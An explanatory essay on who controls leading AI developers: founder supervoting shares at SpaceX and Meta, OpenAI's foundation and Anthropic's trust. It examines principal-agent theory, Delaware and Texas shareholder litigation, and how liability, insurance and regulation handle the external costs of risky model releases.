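# Who should control AI developers: owners, or boards that answer to everyone affected

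## How a company is controlled, and who controls the leading AI developers

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs a company, for whose benefit, and who can replace them. In most companies, the shareholders have final control because they elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are controlled differently. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gives Musk so many votes that the other shareholders have little influence. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors.

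The argument for a nonprofit or a trust is that an AI developer can harm people who own none of its shares, and owners who don't have to pay for that harm have little reason to prevent it. The worry is that the public has no annual meeting at which to vote on directors, so a board meant to answer to everyone may in practice be unaccountable. Can a board that answers to diffuse stakeholders (anyone the company materially affects, including investors, staff, users, suppliers and the public) replace owner control? And does either arrangement work without legislation?

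The track record is short. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Anthropic's shares have been publicly traded only since 19 November 2026.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who put money into it. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. If it fails, its shareholders lose no more than they put in. A share is a unit of ownership in the company. It usually carries a vote, and it gives its holder a claim on whatever remains once the company has paid its staff, lenders, suppliers and taxes. Economists call the holder of this claim the residual claimant.

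Owning shares in a company does not give anyone the right to direct its staff. A pension fund with a large stake in Alphabet, the parent of Google, can vote on who sits on Alphabet's board, but it cannot tell Google's engineers to hold back a model. Managers, rather than directors, run daily operations, under a chief executive who answers to the board. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) write that the board of a typical startup hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and advises on long-run choices such as whether to sell the company.

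Venture capital firms often hold the votes that matter in a young company. They buy stakes in startups in the hope that a few will grow enormously, and in return for the risk they ask for board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights. In one court case that Fan and Nguyen cite, the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the startup NetScaler, while the founder had 3%.

Many founders of technology companies avoid that position by issuing two classes of shares. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and the founder keeps Class B shares, which typically carry ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder holds 10, all Class B. Those 10 shares carry 100 votes and the other 90 carry 90, so the founder has about 53% of the votes and can elect the whole board. Large investors dislike this arrangement. In a June letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional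 Investors (CII, 2026) upheld "one share, one vote" as the principle that keeps a board accountable to all shareholders.

A company's board normally decides whether to remove the chief executive, and a controlling shareholder relies on the power to replace the board, according to the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, quoted in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026). Under the terms in SpaceX's filing, however, only the holders of Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chair. Musk holds around 94% of those shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

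Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning people without close ties to the management. They exempt any "controlled company", one in which a single person or group holds most of the votes. Such a company can also do without independent committees for pay and for nominating directors, as Dastin, Kerber and Wang explain in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (2026), though it still needs an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. SpaceX, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Anthropic are all controlled companies. Not every controlled company uses these exemptions. Most of Meta's directors are independent, and a 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors found insiders in the majority on only 3% to 4% of the boards in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American companies.

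### The directors' duty, and Delaware

Directors manage other people's money, so they owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those the law names. Care means, roughly, finding out the relevant facts before deciding. Loyalty means not using the position to benefit oneself at the company's expense. Directors can meet both duties and still make a bad decision. Delaware's courts will not normally second-guess a business decision that informed directors, with no personal interest in the outcome, made in good faith. Directors who approve a disastrous product after reading the safety reports have therefore probably not breached their duty. A director who votes for a contract with their own firm has a personal interest, and may have to justify the vote.

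In the United States these rules come mostly from the states, and a company can choose which state to incorporate in, wherever its offices are. Courts elsewhere generally apply that state's law to dealings among the company's shareholders, directors and managers. Most large American companies have chosen Delaware, which has a specialist business court and a long record of rulings that lawyers can use to predict future ones. Judges in that court, the Court of Chancery, decide cases without juries. Anthropic has its offices in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's commercial arm. Google and Facebook were Delaware companies when they first sold shares to the public.

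Musk has left. A Delaware judge voided the $56 billion pay package that Tesla, his carmaker, had awarded him, in a case that a holder of just nine Tesla shares had brought. Tesla then moved its legal home to Texas, and SpaceX is a Texas corporation too. (Delaware's Supreme Court reinstated the pay package late in 2025.)

The move to Texas also makes it harder for shareholders to sue. Texas allows a company to block lawsuits from shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock, and SpaceX has adopted that rule. SpaceX was valued at about $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026, according to The Tech Portal, so a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion. SpaceX also requires investors to take disputes to arbitration, so they can't join together in a class action. The founders of Google and Facebook also had supervoting shares, but as Mint points out, shareholders in those companies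 could still sue in Delaware.

### Purpose, appointment and enforcement

Two companies can have directors chosen by much the same people and still differ a great deal in who can sue those directors. People arguing about AI companies tend to confuse these issues. They cite a charter's promise to benefit humanity as though it settled who picks the directors, or the directors' independence as though it settled what the directors must do. It helps to ask separately who picks the directors, what the directors must do, and who can sue them.

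- Whom must the directors serve? This is the question of purpose. In an ordinary Delaware corporation the answer is the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is still a for-profit company, a statute obliges the directors to balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of those whom the company materially affects.
- Who elects the directors, and who can remove them? This is the question of appointment. The answer may be all the shareholders, one founder, or an outside body.
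- Who can make the directors do their duty if they neglect it? This is the question of enforcement, and much of it concerns standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Shareholders often have standing, sometimes only above a minimum stake. A public official may have a hold on the company too: OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 came with commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

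Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, says the company must therefore balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of those its conduct materially affects, and its stated benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust stands in for humanity, which has no vote in the company. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the co-founders can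 decide how that share votes. Investors who buy ordinary Class A shares have the remaining 49.9% between them, so they cannot fill any board seat without the founders' agreement.

Delaware's public benefit corporation statute lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue over the directors' duty to balance interests, but it gives no such right to the users and bystanders whose interests the directors must weigh. The investors who cannot elect a director are therefore among the few who can sue the directors over this duty. A person harmed by one of Anthropic's models could not sue the board for giving too little weight to people like them.

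Anthropic's structure also shows that directors' duties are separate from the power to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company becoming a PBC first and then adding the trust's special shares. If Anthropic had stopped after becoming a PBC, its directors would have had a duty to consider humanity's interests, but investors and founders would still have chosen all of them.

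The power to appoint directors also gives the trust only indirect influence over how the company is run. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in late 2023, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. It can only elect directors who might do so. Those directors may not make the decisions that matter most for safety. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on matters such as whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. If that reading is right, managers could make the decisions the trust exists to influence without deferring to the directors it elects.

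### Who elects the boards

As of late 2026, appointment at five leading developers looks like this.

| Company | Who elects the board |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | The voting shareholders, among whom the founders' supervoting shares give them outsized control |
| Meta | The shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Class B shareholders, in effect Elon Musk, elect a majority; his overall voting majority decides the rest |
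| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' 50.1% vote decides the other three |

Musk has the strongest control of anyone in the table. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), Class B holders can elect most of the board whatever the other shareholders want. Before the listing, Musk controlled roughly 85% of the votes. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, enough to decide any ordinary election.

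The OpenAI row needs a qualification. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the commercial company and a public benefit corporation, under a memorandum with California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a campaign group's analysis of the final terms, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that its right to remove them is "non-exclusive", which means someone else can remove them too.

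The OpenAI Foundation has power over the company despite owning only 26% of it. If each share carried one vote, the other investors could outvote it. The Foundation's board is supposed to watch the company's directors, but it consists largely of those same directors. When the Foundation announced two new directors in July 2026, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY, it named them to both its own board and OpenAI Group's. One exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board.

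A mission guardian is a body, like Anthropic's trust, that has power over a company's board, has no claim on the company's profits, and is responsible for protecting its stated purpose. The OpenAI Foundation fits this description less well because its 26% stake gives it a very large claim on profits, even if the money is for charity. OpenAI's *Our structure* also describes a warrant that would give the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation can replace directors for pursuing growth at the expense of safety, but it would also gain substantially from that growth.

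None of the five fits the textbook model of a company, in which scattered investors elect the board with one vote per share and can remove it. At Meta and SpaceX, "owner control" means control by one man. If Anthropic's general vote filled the four seats that the trust now fills, the seven founders, who already decide the other three, would decide those too, and ordinary shareholders would gain nothing. But economists built the case for owner control around the textbook company, and how much of that case applies to a founder with most of the votes depends on what role the owners were supposed to play.

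## Owner control and the principal-agent theory behind it

In the standard economic account, the owners' role is to watch the managers. A principal is someone who wants a task done, and an agent is the person who does it, with some freedom and interests of their own. Shareholders are the principals and managers are their agents. As early as 1776, Adam Smith wrote that he did not expect company directors, who look after other people's money, to guard it as anxiously as business partners guard their own.

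*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with a quotation from Smith and builds a model of the problem. Edmans (2021), in *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling*, calls it the most cited academic business article of all time but says many practitioners today scorn it. The 1976 paper makes a narrower claim than its reputation suggests.

### The manager who owns a tenth of the company

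Suppose a woman owns all of a company and runs it. She is considering spending $1 million of its money on a grander office that won't help the business. Every dollar the company loses is hers, so she will buy the office only if it is worth at least $1 million to her.

Now suppose she sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager. The office still costs the company $1 million, but only $100,000 of the loss falls on her, so she will buy it if it is worth more than $100,000 to her. If she values it at $300,000, she comes out $200,000 ahead, the other shareholders lose $900,000, and all of them together are $700,000 worse off.

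In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager who keeps a fraction α of the shares loses only α dollars for each company dollar she spends on herself, so she is tempted to spend more as her stake shrinks. In their example she keeps 95% and spends until the last dollar is worth only 95 cents to her.

The buyers of her shares can predict this, so they pay less. Suppose the company would be worth $100 million without the office. Buyers who expect her to purchase it will value the company at $99 million and pay $89.1 million for their 90%. Her remaining 10% is worth $9.9 million, so she ends up with $99 million. She therefore bears the full $1 million cost of an office she values at $300,000. She loses $700,000 because she could not credibly promise to do without it.

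She would therefore pay to be monitored. If an audit costing the company $100,000 would reliably stop the purchase, the company would be worth $99.9 million, and she would be $600,000 better off than with the office. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss that remains. That sum is $100,000 in the audited company, whereas without the audit the company's value falls by $1 million.

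Jensen and Meckling used offices and other perks as a convenient example of the conflict between managers and owners, but they thought the most important conflict was probably over effort. A manager with a small stake in the firm has less reason to take on the trouble of a difficult new venture.

Jensen and Meckling's examples of what a manager may enjoy at the company's expense include charitable contributions as well as office furnishings. Suppose a chief executive delays a profitable AI model because she cares about the safety of strangers. If the delay also protects the company's value, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits, shareholders should welcome it. If it doesn't, she is in the same position in the model as a manager who buys a lavish office, because she has spent the shareholders' money on something she values and they do not. Much of what people hope a safety-minded board would do is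 therefore an agency cost in this model.

### From the model to the shareholders' vote

Jensen and Meckling did not argue that shareholders should choose the board. They assumed, to keep the analysis simple, that outside shareholders have no votes at all. They noted that the right to hire and fire the manager has a value of its own and left it for a later paper. The case for owner control needs some further premises:

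- Shareholders gain from good decisions and lose from bad ones, because they receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else.
- They want the same thing, and they can measure it.
- They can do something about a bad manager: vote, sell their shares or sue.
- Contracts and regulation protect everyone else.

Much of the reasoning about shared goals comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1996 book *The Ownership of Enterprise*. A company's owners have to make decisions together, which is harder when they disagree. Investors mostly want their shares to be worth more, while a workforce of engineers, cleaners and sales staff would have to argue about pay, hours and which office to close. Hansmann saw this as a reason why employee-owned firms tend to be ones where the owners do similar work, such as law partnerships.

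In a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of leaving the interests of everyone but shareholders to contracts and regulation. He argued that a manager who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding alone how to spend the proceeds. He wanted managers to make as much money as they could within the law and ordinary ethical custom, and to leave social problems to governments and to people spending their own money. Jensen and Meckling similarly describe the company as a legal fiction that ties together contracts with staff, suppliers, customers and lenders, and they call it misleading to ask whether the company has social responsibilities.

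For an AI developer, this division of labour depends on how much contracts and regulation cover. Cloud providers, staff and business customers have contracts with the developer, but someone defrauded by a criminal using its chatbot usually has none and can rely only on the law.

None of these writers showed that shareholder control is best for every kind of organisation. Jensen and Meckling wrote that the agency problem also exists in universities, cooperatives and government agencies. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen's central idea was that each form of organisation has its own costs of conflict, so different activities suit different forms. A trust or foundation that controls an AI developer has agency costs too, and it makes sense to compare them with those of shareholder control.

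### What investors in AI developers want

Shareholders in an AI developer gain when the company does well, but they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce their returns unless the company has to pay for it.

Owners may not all want the same thing. Jensen and Meckling assumed that outside owners care about a company only for its effect on their wealth. Many of the largest investors in AI startups are technology companies, and Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that these investors typically care more about strategic aims, such as early access to new technology or a market for their own products.

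The arithmetic of the office example also applies to an investor that sells to the company. A cloud computing company might own 10% of an AI developer and also sell it computing power. If the developer overpays by $1 million, the cloud company loses $100,000 as a shareholder and gains $1 million as a supplier. With enough votes on the board, it could approve contracts that make the other shareholders poorer. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by giving its strategic partners a class of shares with minimal voting rights, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

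Investors have power beyond their votes, though. Weiss points out that a startup depends on whoever supplies its money and computing power, and that those suppliers can influence its directors without holding a board seat. Even directors who care only about the public might give in if the company would otherwise fail.

### Voting at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). If he opposes a shareholder proposal, it fails even when every other shareholder supports it, because their votes total only 40%.

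For years activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, about a week into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with the states that had sued it over the design of Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion across several lawsuits, including up to $16.7 billion for the Oakland case (Insurance Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims*, 2026). Meta also agreed to limit how long young people can scroll and to require a parent's consent before they can switch off certain safety settings. It denied wrongdoing (exchange4media, *Meta agrees to $16.68 billion settlement over alleged social media harms*).

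The evidence doesn't show that Meta would have saved money by listening to the activists. Shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so nobody knows what a successful one would have changed. Even without a controlling founder, shareholders might have voted the proposals down, because limits on scrolling reduce advertising revenue.

If Meta pays the full $18 billion settlement, Zuckerberg, who owns 13% of the company, will bear about $2.3 billion of it and the other shareholders about $15.7 billion. His position is similar to that of a manager who owns a tenth of a company, except that the other shareholders could not have outvoted him. Pressure from state attorneys general changed the products.

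Shareholders who can remove a founder may not want to. Tesla has one vote per share and Musk owns only about 20% of it, but its shareholders mostly use their votes to support him. A proposal from Newground Social Investment, a small investment firm, won 49% of the vote there in November 2025, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. But at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk and endorsed about $158 billion in awards for him in a non-binding vote, as The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reports. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, voted against both. Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed the pay but supported his re-election.

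### SpaceX after its listing

At SpaceX, an outside shareholder will struggle even to get a proposal onto the ballot. According to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), anyone making a proposal must hold at least 3% of the voting shares, the same percentage required for a lawsuit, must have held them for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk was to have about 82% of the votes after the listing, so nobody could reach 67% without soliciting him. These rules do not cover nominations of directors, but Musk decides those elections anyway.

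That leaves investors with selling their shares or refusing to buy them. In Jensen and Meckling's model this should protect investors well, because buyers pay less for shares in a company whose manager they cannot restrain. SpaceX's listing in June 2026, which raised about $85.7 billion, is a rough test. The shares sold at $135, closed their first day at $160.95 and reached $225.64 a few days later, then fell more than 20% from that peak by 23 June, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

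We can't tell from these prices how much investors marked SpaceX down for its weak shareholder rights, because there was no otherwise identical company with ordinary shares to compare it with. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Standard that SpaceX would be such a big part of the stock market that a fund manager who didn't buy it would look bad next to the market if it soared. That is a reason to doubt that the discount was large, since the manager in the model faces buyers who lose nothing by not buying.

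The model also covers only one sale of shares, at a price that reflects how buyers expect the owner to behave. If a real founder behaves worse than expected after the sale, existing shareholders bear most of the loss. The founder pays again only if the company has to raise more money. AI developers often need to, because computing power is expensive, and investors who can refuse to fund the next round have some influence over them even without votes. Investors have less influence over Meta, which can pay its bills from its large advertising business.

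### Suing in Delaware

When directors harm a company, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Meta's shareholders brought one in Delaware against Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers, seeking $8 billion for the damage from repeated violations of users' privacy. Reuters' *Meta investors, Zuckerberg reach settlement to end trial over Facebook privacy litigation* (2025) reports that the two sides settled in July 2025, during the trial. TechDefused's *Zuckerberg signs a cheque for his own company* reports that the defendants agreed to pay $190 million, about 2.4% of the claim.

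Suits like this became harder to bring in March 2025, when Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21. Several court rulings had gone against controlling shareholders, and companies were leaving for Texas and Nevada or threatening to. Supporters wanted to stop the departures. According to LexBlog, some shareholders, plaintiffs' lawyers and members of the state bar opposed the bill because they thought it would make it harder for shareholders to hold boards and controllers accountable.

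The law gives companies a safe harbour for transactions in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. A company that follows the required procedure protects the deal from legal challenge. The law also narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder. According to Morgan Lewis' *Just-Passed Senate Bill Significantly Amends Delaware General Corporation Law* (2025), the new test sets a minimum percentage of the votes and looks at the person's authority over management. The rules apply to past deals too, unless a lawsuit was pending or a shareholder had asked for records by 17 February 2025.

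The rest of the law limits which company records shareholders can see. Shareholders often request records to gather evidence before they sue. Under the new rules they can normally get only formal board materials, such as minutes. To see emails or text messages, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the messages are necessary and essential to their purpose, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures* explains. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) leaves open whether courts will read the compelling-need exception so broadly that the limit has little effect.

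For AI developers, the limit on shareholders' access to records probably matters more than the safe harbours. A decision to release a risky model usually involves no personal conflict, so Delaware's courts would be reluctant to question it even without the safe harbours. To challenge it, shareholders would have to show that the directors had ignored clear warnings, and a safety team's warning may exist only in an email. The limit also applies to shareholders of Anthropic and of OpenAI's commercial arm.

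### Suing in Texas

Texas law makes it harder for SpaceX's shareholders to hold directors liable. It presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. To overcome this presumption, a shareholder must prove a breach of duty that went beyond carelessness and involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

SpaceX shareholders must take most disputes to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. Claims that the court finds it cannot hear go to arbitration, and class actions are banned in both places. It is uncertain whether these rules will survive a challenge. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* notes that federal law strongly supports class-action bans in arbitration agreements, but that a ban on class actions in court raises a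 separate question. SpaceX acknowledges in its filing that judges may refuse to enforce some of the terms.

Lawsuits were an uncertain remedy in Delaware too. The trial judge voided Musk's Tesla pay package because Musk had controlled the process behind it. The state's Supreme Court reinstated the package only because it thought cancelling it was the wrong remedy, and it awarded one dollar to the shareholder who had sued.

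### Which owners fit the theory

"Owner control" can mean control by thousands of scattered shareholders, by a founder with extra votes, or by a parent company. These owners differ in what they stand to lose and what they can do about it.

Scattered shareholders have roughly the right incentives but little reason to act on them. Someone who owns 0.1% of a company gets only 0.1% of any gain from investigating its managers, so a $1 million investigation would have to raise the company's value by $1 billion for that shareholder to break even. Most shareholders sensibly leave the work to others and benefit from what is done by an independent board, the lawyers who bring derivative suits, and the few large funds that read the filings.

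Giving a founder extra votes is easier to defend on grounds of competence than of incentives. Weiss distinguishes managers who harm the public because their interests conflict with the public's from managers who fail to spot a danger. Founders usually know their products far better than outside directors do, so they may be better placed to notice that a model is dangerous. They may also be more willing to wait for a return. Adjusted for share splits, Tesla's shares first sold for a little over $1 and were worth about $389 in the spring of 2026. Many investors credit Musk with the increase.

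But the more of the company a founder sells, the less the founder loses from a bad decision, while extra votes keep the founder in charge. Shortly before SpaceX's listing, Musk had nearly 84% of the votes but owned 42.5% of the company, so a dollar wasted there cost him about 42 cents. The gap between votes and ownership is wider for Zuckerberg at Meta. Anthropic's seven founders also hold votes out of proportion to their shares.

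Mint reports that in July 2025 Musk himself told Tesla's investors he wanted enough votes to steer the company, but that they should still be able to remove him if he went crazy. Nobody can remove him from SpaceX. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in June 2026 that even investors who admire him should worry about a structure that removes all constraints on him.

Musk's interests differ from those of SpaceX's other shareholders. The company's charter lets him run businesses that compete with it, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). He will receive an award of one billion shares only if SpaceX's market value hits certain levels and a million people live permanently on Mars, a goal that some other shareholders may not share. In 2025 SpaceX bought about $131 million worth of Cybertrucks from Tesla, as much as 6% of that vehicle's sales for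 the year. SpaceX may have needed the trucks, but an outside shareholder has little chance of finding out whether it did.

The SpaceX-Tesla merger talks are a larger example. Both companies have formed committees of independent directors to examine a deal, and Musk has said he can't take part in their discussions because he has interests on both sides. As of early December 2026, the companies had not agreed on terms. Some observers fear that SpaceX's shareholders will overpay for Tesla. Musk's shareholdings alone give him a reason to prevent that. If SpaceX overpaid by $10 billion, he would lose roughly $4 billion as a SpaceX shareholder and gain about $2 billion as a Tesla shareholder. By the same arithmetic, Tesla's shareholders have more reason to worry that SpaceX will pay too little.

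Tesla's other shareholders have some protection, since a merger with SpaceX needs approval from a majority of all outstanding Tesla shares. That is weaker protection than a vote limited to shareholders unconnected to Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees*. The merger would also give Musk greater voting control over the combined company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tesla board chair says no merger deal yet with SpaceX*. The value of that control to him can't be measured from shareholdings alone.

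A parent that owns all of a subsidiary comes closest to the sole owner in Jensen and Meckling's example. The parent bears the full loss from any waste, and it can replace the subsidiary's managers without persuading any other shareholder. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and SpaceX wholly owns xAI, which it acquired in February 2026. A parent can still run a subsidiary for the benefit of its other businesses, as a strategic investor might. The parent's own managers are agents too, so its oversight of the subsidiary depends on how well they are supervised. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk controlled both companies.

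Even a corporate parent that wastes nothing and removes bad managers at once has no financial reason to pay for preventing a harm that will never show up in the company's accounts. The same is true of a founder or a pension fund.

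## Costs that owners do not bear

In economics, an external cost is harm that a company does to outsiders and doesn't pay for. The external cost of a powerful AI model could be so large that a board serving its shareholders perfectly makes everyone else less safe.

### A release that earns $20 billion

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model. The release will earn $20 billion, which the shareholders keep whatever happens, perhaps because the company pays it out at once as a dividend. There is a 1% chance that the model causes a disaster costing $10 trillion, including the loss of the entire company.

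| | Shareholders | Everyone, shareholders included |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the release | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Expected loss from a 1% chance of disaster | −$10 billion | −$100 billion |
| Expected result | +$10 billion | −$80 billion |

The shareholders should want the release, and everyone else should want to stop it. With these figures, the shareholders can expect to gain if the risk of disaster is below 2%, but society can expect to gain only if it is below 0.2%.

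They would also disagree about precautions. If another $8 billion of testing would halve the risk, it would cut society's expected losses by $50 billion but the shareholders' by only $5 billion, so a board that served the shareholders would skip the tests.

Supervising the managers better doesn't help here. Every shareholder gains or loses in proportion to their stake, so they would all vote the same way, and a board that followed their wishes more closely would be more likely to approve the release.

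The result depends on the numbers. The $20 billion is only what the company earns, and society would break even if customers gained another $80 billion beyond what they paid. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that AI has large external benefits as well as external costs. A board that serves shareholders will give both too little weight, so it may also neglect a model that would help many people but earn little.

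### When the company cannot pay

Making the company pay for the damage changes nothing in this example, because the disaster destroys the company and leaves it with no money. Limited liability stops the victims from claiming the shareholders' houses and savings. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment-proof."

Liability works much better for harm that the company could survive. Say a model carries a 1% chance of enabling frauds that cost their victims $200 billion. Without liability, the trillion-dollar company's shareholders can ignore the danger. With full liability, their expected loss is $2 billion, so they have reason to spend up to that much to prevent the frauds. Small developers have the least reason to be careful, because they can lose only what they have. Shareholders of a startup worth $2 billion would spend at most $20 million to avoid the same danger.

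Even a very rich developer has little money compared with the cost of a $10 trillion disaster. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Together they would cover about 1.3% of the damage.

Insurance could solve part of the problem because an insurer charges for the risk in advance. Insuring the $9 trillion in losses that would fall on outsiders would cost at least $90 billion, and a company facing that premium would give up a release that earns $20 billion. Insurers can also have better reasons to prevent accidents than the people they insure. A researcher writing for the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of insuring houses against fire. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, which its owner has little reason to pay for, but an insurer that covers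 the whole street benefits from every house that doesn't burn.

Anthropic has told prospective investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, can cover. It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reproduces the passage.

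Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the passage is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The passage is better evidence about who would pay for a catastrophe. Victims would bear any loss beyond what Anthropic and its insurers could cover, unless a government compensated them.

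Insurance is also limited for smaller disasters. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to meet claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A company that insures itself this way still has a reason to avoid lawsuits, but no outside insurer inspects its work or charges it more for taking risks.

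Businesses that use AI models are also losing insurance cover. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

The prices investors pay for shares don't help guard against the risk that AI kills everyone. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. Nobody would be alive to collect on either, so an investor who cares only about returns has no reason to pay less for the shares because of that risk.

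### Regulation and investors with shares in everything

Friedman argued that government should deal with such harms. A safety rule applies before the harm happens, so it can work even if the company couldn't pay for the damage afterwards. A regulator could order the $8 billion of testing.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that regulation alone will be enough. Regulators know less about AI than the companies do and may come to share the industry's view of the risks. Developers can move abroad. Governments may also want powerful AI for their armed forces, which makes them less eager to restrain it.

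These are reasons to expect gaps in regulation, but a cautious board has trouble filling them alone. If a rival is going to release an equally dangerous model next month, a company that withholds its own gives up $20 billion and may prevent no harm. A board that cared only about humanity would face the same problem, but a rule that bound both companies would remove it.

Another reply is that pension funds and index funds own small stakes in almost every listed company, so a disaster that wrecked the economy would cost them much more than their investment in one AI developer. In the example, the release stops being worthwhile for these investors once more than $1 trillion of the outsiders' $9 trillion loss falls on other companies they own.

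Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A fund that owned shares in every developer would have to consider that harm, whichever developer caused the accident.

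But these funds don't control the leading AI developers. Musk and Zuckerberg can outvote them, and a founder with most of his wealth in one or two companies loses much less than a fund when the rest of the economy suffers. Harm also affects a fund's returns only if it reduces profits somewhere. A repressive government that used AI to spy on its citizens might do no damage to a pension fund's portfolio.

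### Shareholders with a conscience

Shareholders may care about strangers. In the 2017 paper *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales therefore argued that companies should serve everything their shareholders want, including their ethical concerns, and not just the share price.

Friedman wanted companies to make money and let their shareholders spend it on good causes. That works when shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but often they can't. In Hart and Zingales's example, it is more efficient not to burn coal than to scrub the pollution out of the air afterwards. Shareholders in an AI developer face an even harder problem, because they can't use their dividends to get back a dangerous model once criminals have copied it.

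Shareholders would need only modest concern for outsiders to reject the $20 billion release. They expect to gain $10 billion from it, while outsiders expect to lose $90 billion. Shareholders who minded a dollar of loss to a stranger as much as 12 cents of loss to themselves would vote against it.

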